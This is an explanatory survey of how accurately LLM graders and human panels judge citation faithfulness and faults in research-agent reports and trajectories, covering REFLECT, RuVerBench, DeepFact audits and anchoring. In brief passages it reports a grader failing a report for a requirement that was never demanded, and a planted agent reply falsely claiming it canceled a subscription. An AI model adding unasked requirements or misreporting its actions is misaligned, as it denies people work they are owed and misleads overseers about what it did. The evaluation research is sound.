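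Having GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering helped it tell good citations from bad ones. False passes fell from 52% to 40% and false fails from 16% to 13%. Stricter instructions, by contrast, mostly made the models more likely to reject any citation, good or bad.

### Similar skill, different thresholds

Many graders can return a score for how likely it is that a source supports a claim. The evaluator passes claims above a chosen threshold, so a strict grader and a lenient one may be equally skilled. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, tested this on 208 scientific claims that people had labeled. At their usual thresholds, these three graders behaved very differently:

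| Grader | False pass rate | False fail rate |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check citations | 46% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 54% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, a small model trained to recognize when one text follows from another | 3% | 75% |

When Goo and colleagues set the thresholds so that each grader caught the same share of unsupported claims, the three performed about equally well. Most of the difference in their performance had come from their original thresholds.

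The choice of threshold can change an agent's score severalfold. Goo and colleagues applied five graders to the same cited answers, and the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Much of the increase came from strict graders rejecting good citations. The graders also flagged different citations. In a sample of 300 cited sentences, another grader accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that one grader flagged.

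A grader's threshold that works on easy cases can fail on hard ones. At the threshold Goo and colleagues chose, AttrScore-3B caught 90% of the unsupported pairs in a set where the wrong passages came from elsewhere in the same paper. At the same threshold, it caught only 37% of the claims that people had labeled unsupported. The passages paired with those claims were usually on topic, as a research agent's sources usually are. Testing a grader on claims paired with randomly chosen passages may therefore greatly overestimate how many real errors it will catch.

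### A newer grader on misattributed numbers

Claude Opus 5.5 is the newest grader with published error rates of this kind. In October 2026, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had it decide whether numbers in agent-written papers came from the experiments the papers described. They gave it the same guidelines, text and best-matching file entries that the human annotators had seen.

Opus 5.5 recognized about 95% of the 158 traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones, a false pass rate of 36%. All 19 were real numbers from a different experiment, metric or run. It rejected all six numbers that had no source in the files. It too did much worse when the evidence was similar than when it was missing.

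The actual false pass rate may be even higher. When the main annotator relabeled 20 numbers without seeing the original labels, five verdicts changed, all towards "wrong source".

A number was more likely to be traceable when two different methods both accepted it. Among numbers not used in tuning, Opus 5.5 and the researchers' own number-checking program both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. But those 51 were only 54% of the traceable numbers, which left the rest for people to check.

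### When the gold label is wrong

Older graders often passed unsupported claims. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined seven datasets into a test in which half of the claims were supported. On ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, GPT-4 passed about 66% of the unsupported claims and failed 16% of the supported ones when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it passed 53% of the unsupported claims and failed 28% of the supported ones. Training on such examples helped, but a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 still averaged an F1 of only about 0.80.

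Some of these errors were not the graders' fault. Li and colleagues studied more than 300 of GPT-3.5's errors and found that about two-thirds came from overlooking details or failing to draw simple inferences. Another 27% happened because the annotators had seen the whole web page, while the model had only an extract.

Many gold labels are themselves doubtful. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 labeled examples from 14 datasets and had four language models grade them. They picked out 344 examples in which a model disagreed with the label and gave reasons that three further automated checks accepted. The researchers then read these examples themselves:

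- **The label was wrong:** 117 examples
- **The example was ambiguous:** 159 examples
- **The model was wrong:** 68 examples

Some examples were ambiguous because the document left out context or because a phrase had more than one meaning. Others required outside knowledge, such as knowing that the "Red Devils" are the football club Manchester United. Numbers were also hard to judge. For example, it was unclear whether a source that gives 1,000.3 supports a claim of 1,000.

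Most of the corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported". In a sample of 100 ExpertQA claims, for example, the labels went from 50 supported and 50 unsupported to 57 supported, 29 unsupported and 14 ambiguous. Some of GPT-4's apparent false passes on that dataset were therefore probably correct.

Correcting the labels also changed the ranking of the graders. MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, dropped from second to fifth of nine, while OpenAI's o1 moved up to second as its F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.85. Part of this rise was inevitable, because Seo and colleagues looked for bad labels only where at least one of four language models had disagreed with the label. They left those four models out of the ranking, but the procedure still favors graders that reason like them. Adding nine worked examples to the instructions improved 11 of the 12 general-purpose models they tested.

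### Where graders and people part ways

Partial support is a common source of disagreement. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained human judges on 6,742 pairs of sentences and cited passages. GPT-4o and the judges agreed on whether a pair showed full, partial or no support only 56% of the time. The human judges labelled 35% of the pairs "no support", while GPT-4o labelled 18% that way, often because it gave partial credit to a passage that only shared the sentence's theme. GPT-4o also sometimes ignored the end of a sentence or confused related terms such as "police" and "security specialists".

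The human judges also made mistakes, such as missing a statement in the middle of a passage. When another person rejudged a sample of the disagreements, the new verdicts matched GPT-4o's 51% of the time and the original judges' 31%. Some of GPT-4o's apparent leniency was therefore human error.

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, found a similar tendency in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fifteen researchers checked 80 claims from computer science reports and agreed with the grader 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the grader had passed a claim that the researcher failed. Unclear writing explained part of the disagreement. The researchers often found the claims from one system, Elicit, confusing, and agreement rose to 75% without them.

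In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five automated graders on 11 datasets and found them biased against text that heavily paraphrased its source or drew on widely separated parts of it. Research reports do both, so a grader with this bias may score an agent lower for synthesizing its sources than for copying them.

Graders tend to be better at noticing that something is wrong with a claim than at identifying the fault. *GANDR* (2026), a study of automatically written legal answers, compared a language-model grader with two annotators. The grader flagged 87.5% of the claims that the annotators considered weak, and 80% of its flags were right. But when it had to choose among four verdicts, including "partial", "unsupported" and "miscited", it matched the annotators only 46% of the time. An evaluator can use a grader like this to choose which claims to reread, but its counts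 of each kind of fault are unreliable.

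## How well graders find faults in long reports and trajectories

A grader that receives one claim and one page has only two short texts to compare. Many evaluations instead give it a whole report or trajectory, and it has to find the faults itself. Researchers test this by making one harmful change at a known place in a run and checking whether the grader reacts.

### Planting a fault

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, published a test of this kind, called REFLECT, in May 2026. They built and ran it in four steps:

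1. **Choose a run.** They took trajectories and reports from existing research agents. A run could contain other errors, as long as the planned fault was not already at the place they would edit.
2. **Insert one fault.** A language model rewrote one step or passage so that it contained a chosen type of fault, and left everything else unchanged.
3. **Check the edit.** Two annotators confirmed that the new version had the fault, that the original did not, and that the edit had caused no other serious problem. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.86.
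4. **Score both versions.** The grader scored each version separately. If the original scored higher, the fault counted as detected.

The test includes 140 faults in agents' reasoning (such as ignoring relevant evidence), 132 in their use of tools (such as searching for the wrong year), and 200 in reports (such as invented facts).

In one example, a report describes the Black-Litterman model, a method for choosing investments. It cites source 6 for the model's assumption that the market portfolio is optimal, and source 7 for how the model calculates expected returns. The faulty version only swaps the two citation numbers, so a grader has to compare the sentences with the two sources to catch the error. Wang, He and colleagues do not state whether the graders of reports received the cited pages. Without those pages, a grader could only guess from the titles in the reference list.

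Some of the other planted faults are trivial. One changes "admits" to "admit" in a report on differential equations. A grader could notice this and still reasonably give both versions the same score.

### What the detection rates mean

These are the results for six of the 14 graders, each scoring whole trajectories or reports under a rubric:

| Grader | Reasoning faults | Tool-use faults | Report faults |
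|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

The best rates were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports. GPT-5.3-Codex led on tool use and on reports by only two cases each, so the exact order means little. The best grader detected 52% of the 83 report faults that involved citations, missing evidence or invented facts.

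Wang, He and colleagues conclude that current graders are unreliable. But they count a tie as a failure, so a grader can score below 50% without overlooking most of the faults. The grader gives each whole trajectory four scores from 1 to 5, which the researchers average. The original and altered versions tie if the altered step does not move any of the four scores by a full point. Qwen3-32B detected none of the 140 reasoning faults. Random scores would have put the original ahead in some of those pairs, so the model almost certainly gave both versions the same score in nearly every pair.

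Nor is 50% the chance level. If a grader's scores have nothing to do with the fault, then

Detection rate = (1 − share of ties) ÷ 2

A grader that guesses and ties in 60% of pairs, for example, would detect 20% of the faults by luck. GPT-OSS-120B detected 45.7%. If it tied in all the other pairs, it never preferred a faulty version, and its only weakness was a coarse scale. If it preferred the faulty version in another 45.7% of pairs and tied in the rest, it was guessing. The paper does not report ties separately from pairs where the grader preferred the faulty version, so readers can't tell which description is closer.

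Graders probably often give tied scores when they score reports separately. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on reports that different agents had written for the same task. When the graders scored each report separately, many scores tied because they clustered at 80 and 85. DeepSeek-V3 identified the better of two reports 51% of the time this way, but 80% of the time when it compared them directly. Across the models tested, direct comparison was about 25 percentage points more accurate at identifying the better report in a pair. However, changing the order of the reports in a direct comparison shifted accuracy by up to 7 points. Other language models with detailed rubrics supplied most of the correct answers in this test, so those answers are less certain than planted faults.

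### Asking for a verdict instead of a score

An evaluator can avoid ties by asking the grader whether a run contains a fault. However, a grader could then detect every fault by flagging every run. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, therefore uses a measure that takes false alarms into account:

Paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their original versions flagged

A perfect grader has a paired discrimination of 1, and one that can't tell faulty runs from clean ones has a paired discrimination of 0. Mohammadi wrote a program that handles customer-service requests correctly in six steps, then planted 300 faults of six types in its runs. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also every clean run, so its paired discrimination was about 0. Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to check each step, flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones, for a paired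 discrimination of 0.83.

The same model did far worse when it received only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the clean ones, and its paired discrimination fell to 0.16. Two-thirds of the faults did not change the reply, so no grader could have found them from the reply alone. For example, the agent might issue the right refund without first checking whether the customer was eligible.

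Even when given every step, Qwen2.5-14B rarely flagged false statements in the reply itself. In one run, the reply ended with a claim that the agent had also canceled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the trajectory. The model confirmed that all six steps were correct and passed the run. Mohammadi used four invented sentences of this kind. The model caught one of them all eight times and the other three only once in 42 runs. Faults of this kind matter most for faithfulness, but the overall score of 0.83 does not show how often the model missed them.

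Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 faults in the runs of medical agents that look up patient records and place orders. Six open-weight graders with access to the full trajectories averaged a paired discrimination of 0.75. Showing graders the data that the records system returned, and not just the agent's actions, raised paired discrimination by 0.39, while changing the graders' instructions made a difference of at most 0.10.

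The hardest fault to detect was a misreported value, where the agent's answer or reasoning contradicted the patient's record; paired discrimination was only 0.45. Ghafouri read 40 explanations in which a grader had called a run safe. In nine of them the grader acknowledged the contradiction, so some misses occurred because the grader didn't count the contradiction as a fault, rather than because it failed to notice it.

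Both tests used fairly small models and short runs, so their results may not carry over to research trajectories. One technical advantage they have over REFLECT is that Mohammadi and Ghafouri each reran any search or lookup they altered, so the trajectory contained the real result. In REFLECT, Wang, He and colleagues left the surrounding steps unchanged. In one of their examples, the edit redirects a search about dark matter from one experiment to another that the agent had already covered. If the next step still contains results from the original search, the mismatch gives the grader a clue that a real error would not.

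### Grading one step at a time

Wang, He and colleagues also had graders judge a single step or passage. For a trajectory, the grader received the user's question, all the earlier steps and the step to be judged. Detection rates rose for all four graders they tested this way. These are the results with a rubric:

| Grader | Reasoning: whole trajectory | Reasoning: one step | Report: whole | Report: one passage |
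|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |

Without a rubric, the gains ranged from 3 to 34 points. Part of the improvement probably comes from fewer ties, since a fault makes up a much larger share of a single passage than of a whole report.

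The comparison also favors step-by-step grading, because the researchers gave the grader the step they had altered. In ordinary use, nobody knows where the fault is, so the grader has to judge every step, as in DeepHalluBench, and may wrongly flag sound ones. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of sound steps and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in 64% of 20-step trajectories that have no faults. REFLECT does not measure false alarms of this kind.

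*AgentProcessBench*, by Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), tests step-by-step grading on errors that agents made themselves. Two people independently labeled each of 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories as correct, neutral or wrong, and settled disagreements by discussion. The tasks included web research, tool use and customer service. The best of 20 graders, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning turned on, matched 82% of the labels, but it identified the first wrong step, or the absence of one, in only 66% of trajectories. The two graders that Fan and colleagues examined most closely also labeled too many steps correct, especially neutral ones, such as a search that found nothing useful.

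### Rubrics and written reasoning

Wang, He and colleagues compared rubric scores with a single overall score from 1 to 10. On reports, the rubric helped all four graders, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate for single passages from 23% to 57%. On trajectories, the effects were mixed. GPT-5.4's rate for whole trajectories rose from 23% to 37%, but Qwen3-32B's rate for single steps fell from 34% to 21%. The researchers suggest that weaker graders struggle to apply several criteria at once to a long trajectory.

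A rubric may also help by breaking ties, because an average of four scores from 1 to 5 has 17 possible values, while the overall score has only 10. This can't be the whole explanation, since rubrics sometimes made detection worse.

Writing out their reasoning before scoring mainly helped strong graders applying a rubric to reports. It had no consistent effect when graders scored trajectories. The agent's own reasoning could distract them. When Ghafouri included it in the trajectory, the graders' paired discrimination on misreported values fell by 0.18.

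### Faults that only the whole document reveals

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro detected two types of fault better when they received the whole text. One was shallow reflection, where the agent sums up what it has done without noticing what is missing or changing its plan. The other was drifting off topic. For instance, in a report on why Ethiopian universities adopt digital tools, Wang, He and colleagues replaced a sentence about the universities' readiness with one about the design of learning software. The new sentence reads well and is still about digital education, so the drift is easier to see next to the rest of the report.

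The grader detected repeated searches more easily when it checked one step at a time, probably because it also received the earlier steps and could compare them. It also detected incomplete coverage more easily in single passages, but this may be because of how the researchers planted it. In their example, they shortened one explanation, which left a visibly thin passage.

Real reports can leave out far more. One user asked how countries in Europe, Asia and the Americas had become developed nations after the Second World War. The agent's report covered West Germany and Japan in depth but barely mentioned the Americas. A grader that checks one passage at a time could pass every passage in it, so evaluators who grade this way need a separate check of the whole report for gaps and contradictions.

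### Choosing the best of several versions

Some systems produce several answers and keep the one that a grader scores highest. Wang, He and colleagues tested this with groups of one original run and four to seven faulty versions of it. The grader succeeded only if it scored the original above every faulty version. Accuracy was lower than for single pairs, and the drop was largest for trajectories.

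Some of this drop is unavoidable. A grader that guesses and never gives ties would be right half the time with two versions, but only a fifth to an eighth of the time with these larger groups. Any tie for first place also counts as a failure. When graders compare reports directly, adding candidates does not always lower accuracy. In the test by Liu, Zhong and colleagues, GPT-4.1 picked the better report in 92% of pairs but the best of three 60% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 82% to 91%. The groups contained different reports, so the number of candidates is not the only cause of these changes.

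### Checking one requirement in a long text

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well graders check single yes-or-no requirements, such as that a report's table must include the title of each study. Its benchmark, RuVerBench (June 2026), has 2,458 items, each pairing one requirement with an agent's output. The output is a research report in 1,615 items (about 7,100 tokens on average) and a coding agent's trajectory in the other 843 (about 49,400 tokens on average).

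The researchers took the requirements from existing benchmarks and removed about 6% as ambiguous or impossible to check. One such requirement was to use "the most up-to-date" information, with no date to measure it against. Graders still face requirements like this in ordinary use, so they may be less accurate there. Two groups of people then labeled every item independently. They agreed on 90.4% of items (kappa 0.81), and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

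RuVerBench scores graders by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of satisfied requirements they pass and the share of unsatisfied requirements they fail. Guessing scores 50%. The best model on research reports was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with 94.7%, and the best on coding trajectories was GPT-5.4, with 89.4%. The two groups of people averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on trajectories. These human scores are somewhat too high, because when both groups made the same mistake, it was counted as the correct answer.

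When Peng and colleagues read the graders' mistakes, they found two main types:

- **Accepting partial evidence.** One requirement was that all the information in a report come from 2019 to 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed the report because it stated that time frame, and missed older evidence in the text.
- **Adding requirements.** One report described a GitHub filter that catches suggestions matching public code. Claude Opus 4.7 failed it because the report did not call the filter a necessary safeguard, which the requirement did not demand.

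GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly made different mistakes, with an average overlap of 16% on research reports, so a second model could catch many of the first one's errors. Asking the same model again helped less. On research reports, taking a majority vote over three to nine of its answers added at most 1.2 points.

Majority voting makes a grader more accurate on items it usually gets right and less accurate on items it usually gets wrong. If a grader answers an item correctly 80% of the time, a majority of three votes is correct 90% of the time. If it is correct only 30% of the time, the majority is correct 22% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding items, and its overall score was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one.

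RuVerBench does not measure faithfulness to sources. For research reports, the graders received the question and the report but not the cited pages. A grader that reliably judges whether a report discusses a topic may still be poor at checking whether a source supports the report's claims about it.

### Why the results look worse than for single claims

When Leung and colleagues tested graders on single claim–citation pairs, the graders rejected 86% to 98% of unsupported claims. REFLECT's best rates are far lower, and at least three differences between the tests contribute to the gap.

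In RuVerBench, 17 of the 18 graders did worse on coding trajectories than on research reports. The trajectories are about seven times as long, but coding is also a different kind of task, so length may not explain the whole gap.

A grader tested on a single claim-source pair is given both the claim and the page. In a trajectory, it may have to connect a search, its result and a sentence written many steps later. This gets harder when the grader has to check several requirements at once. When Peng and colleagues combined five requirements about a coding trajectory in one grading call, Kimi K2.6's balanced accuracy fell by 20 points and GLM-5.1's by 35. On research reports, combining up to four requirements lowered balanced accuracy by at most 6.5 points.

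**Scores in place of verdicts.** Four models graded reports in both REFLECT and RuVerBench, with very different results:

| Grader | REFLECT: faults detected in whole reports | RuVerBench: balanced accuracy on research reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.0% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5% | 94.7% |

Both tests used research reports, so length can't explain most of this gap. RuVerBench's graders judged whether one stated requirement was met, while REFLECT's graders had to lower a general score because of a fault that nobody had pointed out to them. The four models also rank in opposite order in the two tests. That could be a coincidence with so few models, but graders also do better on REFLECT when they spread their scores out, because they tie less often, and this has little to do with how well they read a report.

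## How small human panels check graders, and how reliable the people are

Gold labels usually come from people, so when a person misreads a page and the grader doesn't, the disagreement is counted as the grader's error. If both make the same mistake, it goes unnoticed. Measured agreement also depends on whom the evaluators recruit, how many people judge each claim, whether those people see the grader's verdict first, and how disagreements are settled. These choices account for much of the variation across recent studies, in which people agreed with graders anywhere from about half the time to 97.5% of the time.

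### Testing experts on claims with known answers

To measure how often experts are wrong, researchers need claims whose answers they already know. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, hid 143 such claims among the 621 they gave to specialists. They made 120 by planting an error in a sentence from a research agent's report. One edit swapped the two papers credited with findings about antibiotic resistance in soil. Another changed a rate of one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. The other 23 claims were narrow, sound ones that a language model and then a person had checked against their citations.

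The specialists were PhD students in five fields, including control theory and public health, and each had published in their field as first author. They wrote their own research questions and chose the reports they felt most confident checking. They earned about $30 an hour on average and knew that full payment depended on passing hidden tests. Even so, they correctly judged only 60.8% of the claims with known answers.

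Their task was harder than checking a citation because they had to decide whether the scientific literature as a whole supported each claim. A difficult claim could take hours. The 60.8% is therefore not an estimate of how often people misjudge a claim against one cited page.

The specialists' main weakness was accepting false claims. Of the 143 claims, 120 contained errors, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 84%. The specialists made 56 mistakes. Even if they wrongly rejected all 23 sound claims, they would still have accepted 33 of the 120 false ones, more than a quarter.

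In a pilot study, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues had noted two likely causes. Annotators' attention faded over long sessions, and even a small mismatch in expertise made them slower and less accurate. For example, a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning struggled with a report on models that retrieve documents, although both topics belong to the same field.

People also make mistakes on the simpler task of comparing one sentence with one passage. In the TREC 2024 study, Thakur and colleagues found that trained judges occasionally labeled a sentence "full support" when the passage did not support it at all. One such sentence was about when Taylor Swift started dating Harry Styles. The researchers suspect that judges sometimes relied on what they already knew about a topic instead of judging only what the passage said.

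### Reopening labels when there is new evidence

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues responded with a procedure they call audit-then-score, in which no label is final:

1. **Label.** An expert judges each claim unaided.
2. **Challenge.** A language-model agent checks the same claims. Where it disagrees with the expert, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
3. **Audit.** The expert compares the two arguments and changes the label only if the agent's is stronger.
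4. **Score.** The researchers score the agent against the revised labels.

In the study, the same experts followed this procedure with three agents in turn. The second and third were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own fact-checking system. The experts did not know how good each agent was, and the researchers warned them that both the agents and the experts' own earlier labels contained mistakes.

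| Round | Agent the experts audited | Claims needing expert work | Share of experts' time | Accuracy on known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The published percentages make it possible to reconstruct what happened to the 143 known-answer claims in the first audit:

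- **Expert wrong, agent right (40 claims):** the expert switched to the right answer on 32.
- **Expert right, agent wrong (23 claims):** the expert kept the right answer on 19 and switched to the wrong one on 4.
- **Both wrong (16 claims):** the expert corrected none.
- **Both right (64 claims):** the expert changed none.

The agent alone was right on 73% of the claims, so the expert and agent did better together than either did alone. The experts rejected most of the agent's bad advice, so they were not simply deferring to it. But an audit reopens only the labels that the agent disputes, so a mistake that the expert and agent share stays in the benchmark until another agent challenges it.

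Some of the improvement may have other causes. The experts saw the same claims several times, and no comparison group reviewed the claims again without an agent's help. Also, 84% of the known-answer claims are false, so an agent that made experts more inclined to reject claims would raise their accuracy on that set. It could lower their accuracy on ordinary claims from the same reports, of which only 27% were unsupported according to the final labels.

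Audits can also favor the agents that take part in them. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 scored 83.4% against the final labels, while the best rival using the same model scored 69.1%. The experts had revised those labels over two rounds after reading DeepFact-Eval's arguments, but the rival had no chance to challenge them. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues recognize that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to the reasoning of the agents that challenge it. They plan to have experts recheck the labels whenever updates change more than 5% of the verdicts.

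A small panel may not have time to audit every dispute. The researchers used the recorded decisions to simulate experts auditing only a random share of the disputes in each round. Accuracy after three rounds would have been 89.5% if experts had audited three-quarters of the disputes, almost the same as if they had audited all of them. It would have been 76.2% if they had audited one-quarter.

They also simulated a stricter rule under which a label changed only if a second agent agreed with the expert. This raised accuracy from 86% to 88% in the second round and lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third. These differences are about three claims and one claim out of 143, too few to show which rule is better.

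### Adding more experts

Having several people judge each claim and taking the majority verdict, a more familiar remedy, helps little if each person is often wrong. If every expert is right 60.8% of the time, all the claims are equally hard, and the experts' mistakes are independent, a majority of three would be right 66% of the time and a majority of five 70%. The first audit was right 80% of the time and took about a third as much time as the original labeling, while two extra experts would have tripled the work.

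People's mistakes are not independent. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues found in their pilot that second annotators who knew a topic slightly less well often deferred to the first. Annotators also tended to settle on the same superficial reading. Both habits raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

High agreement is weak evidence that a panel is right, because two people can both accept the same error if it sounds plausible. Researchers can detect such shared mistakes by hiding claims with known answers among those the panel checks, at least for the kinds of error they think to plant.

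### Preferences between whole reports

Many evaluators ask people which of two reports is better, rather than having them label individual claims, and then check whether the grader gives the preferred report the higher score. Hwang and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, examined how informative this check is. They used ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions that scores a report by averaging its coverage of the necessary points, the relevance of its paragraphs, its citation precision and its citation recall. The benchmark's standard grader is Gemini 2.5 Flash.

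Five experts, hired through a freelancing site, ranked reports three at a time, with ties allowed. Two experts ranked each set of three, and each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes. The rankings covered 200 questions and gave 600 comparisons between pairs of reports.

The two experts agreed on 55% of these pairs, and the grader agreed with them on 52%. Five other grader models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave similar results.

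How ties are counted matters more. The 55% figure treats a pair as a disagreement when one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Hwang and colleagues report that giving half credit for these pairs raises agreement to 82.9%. But half credit could raise 55% to at most 77.5%, so they may have given full credit. If so, the experts picked opposite winners in only about 17% of pairs.

Preferences worked better for ranking whole systems. Across the six systems, the rank correlation between the grader's scores and the experts' preferences was 0.40, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It rose to 0.70 without Elicit, which the grader placed second and the experts fifth. Hwang and colleagues had reformatted all the reports to look alike, which they suspect hurt Elicit's. For individual reports, the correlation was 0.25.

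The choice of systems also affects agreement, even with the same experts and the same grader:

| Systems compared | Agreement between experts | Agreement between grader and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Two of very different quality | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| Three of very different quality | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| The best two, similar in quality | 55.3% | 43.4% |

So an evaluator could report that a grader agrees with people 84% or 43% of the time, depending on which pair of systems the panel compared. The lower figure matters more to a developer choosing between two good systems.

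### Labels made for one measure

People weigh different qualities when they choose between reports, so their preferences are weak evidence about any single measure. One expert's preferences mostly followed that expert's own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. If a citation score doesn't match an expert's preferences, the grader may have scored the citations wrongly, or the expert may have cared more about something else.

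Hwang and colleagues therefore asked experts to judge each measure separately. This took about 90 minutes for three reports, roughly twice as long as ranking alone. They did it once with "near-experts", who picked questions in or near their field, and once with "deep experts", who wrote questions about topics they knew intimately. The table shows how often the grader's score on each measure picked the same winner, or the same tie, as the experts did:

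| Grader's measure | Near-experts: overall preference | Near-experts: same measure | Deep experts: overall preference | Deep experts: same measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

Labels made for the measure helped greatly with coverage but hardly at all with citation precision. One reason may be that each expert chose five to eight important claims from a report, while the grader extracted its own list. The expert and the grader could disagree about a report's citations only because they had checked different claims.

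Hwang and colleagues removed this problem in the follow-up study of 80 claims, where 15 researchers judged the same claims and citations as the grader. The researchers agreed with the grader on 75% of citations and 69% of claims. These figures measure agreement on single verdicts rather than on which report was better, so they are not directly comparable with the table. They are more useful for testing a citation grader because each disagreement concerns a particular claim and source that someone can reread.

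### How much expertise the panel needs

The grader's overall score matched near-experts' overall preferences in 65% of pairs and deep experts' in 57%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that language models judge reports more like general researchers than specialists. The evidence for this is thin, since the comparison uses 60 pairs for the near-experts and 75 for the deep experts. The second study also used different questions, added one expert, and replaced Elicit, the main source of disagreement in the earlier rankings, with another system.

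Hwang and colleagues also tested how firmly the experts held their views. They took 151 cases in which an expert and the grader had disagreed about a paragraph's relevance, and showed the expert the grader's answer, with its reasons where available. Near-experts and deep experts both insisted on their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts more often switched to the grader's answer, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective.

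This suggests that people are easier to persuade on topics they know less well. It does not show whether they were right to change their minds, because the cases had no known answers.

These results favor matching the panel to the question. Only a specialist is likely to notice that a report on soil bacteria overlooks an important line of research. Checking whether a page gives a rate of one in 1,000 mainly takes careful reading, and a trained layperson may do it just as well. None of these studies gave specialists and laypeople the same claims and sources, so the size of any difference between them is unknown.

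### Seeing the grader's verdict first

Reviewing a verdict is usually quicker than making one from scratch, so some panels start from the grader's verdicts. This risks anchoring, where people stay close to an answer they have already seen.

Thakur and colleagues tried both methods. Judges who labeled sentences from scratch agreed with GPT-4o 56% of the time, as mentioned earlier. When judges saw GPT-4o's labels for other sentences and could edit them, they kept 72% of the labels. The two sets of sentences covered different topics, 22 for labeling from scratch and 14 for editing, so anchoring may not explain the whole gap. But GPT-4o gave a similar mix of labels in both sets, with full support for 46% of sentences in the first and 49% in the second, and no support for 18% and 19%.

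Higher agreement could also mean that GPT-4o's labels helped the judges notice things they would have missed. But the person who rejudged a sample of the disagreements also rejudged labels that the judges had edited, agreeing with GPT-4o on 52% of them and with the judge on 37%. Many of the edits therefore probably made the labels worse, although this rests on one person's opinion.

Experts in the *DeepFact* audits also saw a model's verdict, and the corrections far outnumbered the new mistakes. But they had already recorded their own answers and could compare them with the agent's evidence, whereas the TREC judges saw only a label, before they had formed a view. Having people record a verdict first also lets evaluators measure how often the grader's verdict changes their minds, and in which direction.

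### When people only approve or reject

The highest agreement comes from a panel that reviewed the grader's scores rather than giving its own. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, built a research agent called DualGraph and used a language model to compare its reports with others. To check that grader, they showed 10 reports to five annotators with research experience, along with the grader's scores and reasons on 254 criteria. The annotators marked each score and its reasons as "reasonable" or "unreasonable". Of their 1,270 judgments, 1,238 (97.5%) were "reasonable", and all five annotators approved on 225 of the criteria. The criteria covered the general quality of the reports, not whether sources supported the claims.

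Shi and colleagues call this strong evidence that the grader is reliable. But "reasonable" is a low standard, because an annotator who would have given a 6 might also find an 8 reasonable. The annotators also read the grader's argument before forming their own view, and language models can produce fluent arguments for a wrong verdict.

A mediocre grader can still get a high approval rate. Suppose annotators approve every correct verdict and nine out of ten wrong ones. A grader that is right only 75% of the time would then have an approval rate of 75% + (0.9 × 25%), or 97.5%. The grader in the study could be much more accurate than that, but the study cannot show it because nobody measured how often the annotators would reject a wrong verdict. Evaluators could measure this by secretly replacing some of the grader's verdicts with wrong ones.

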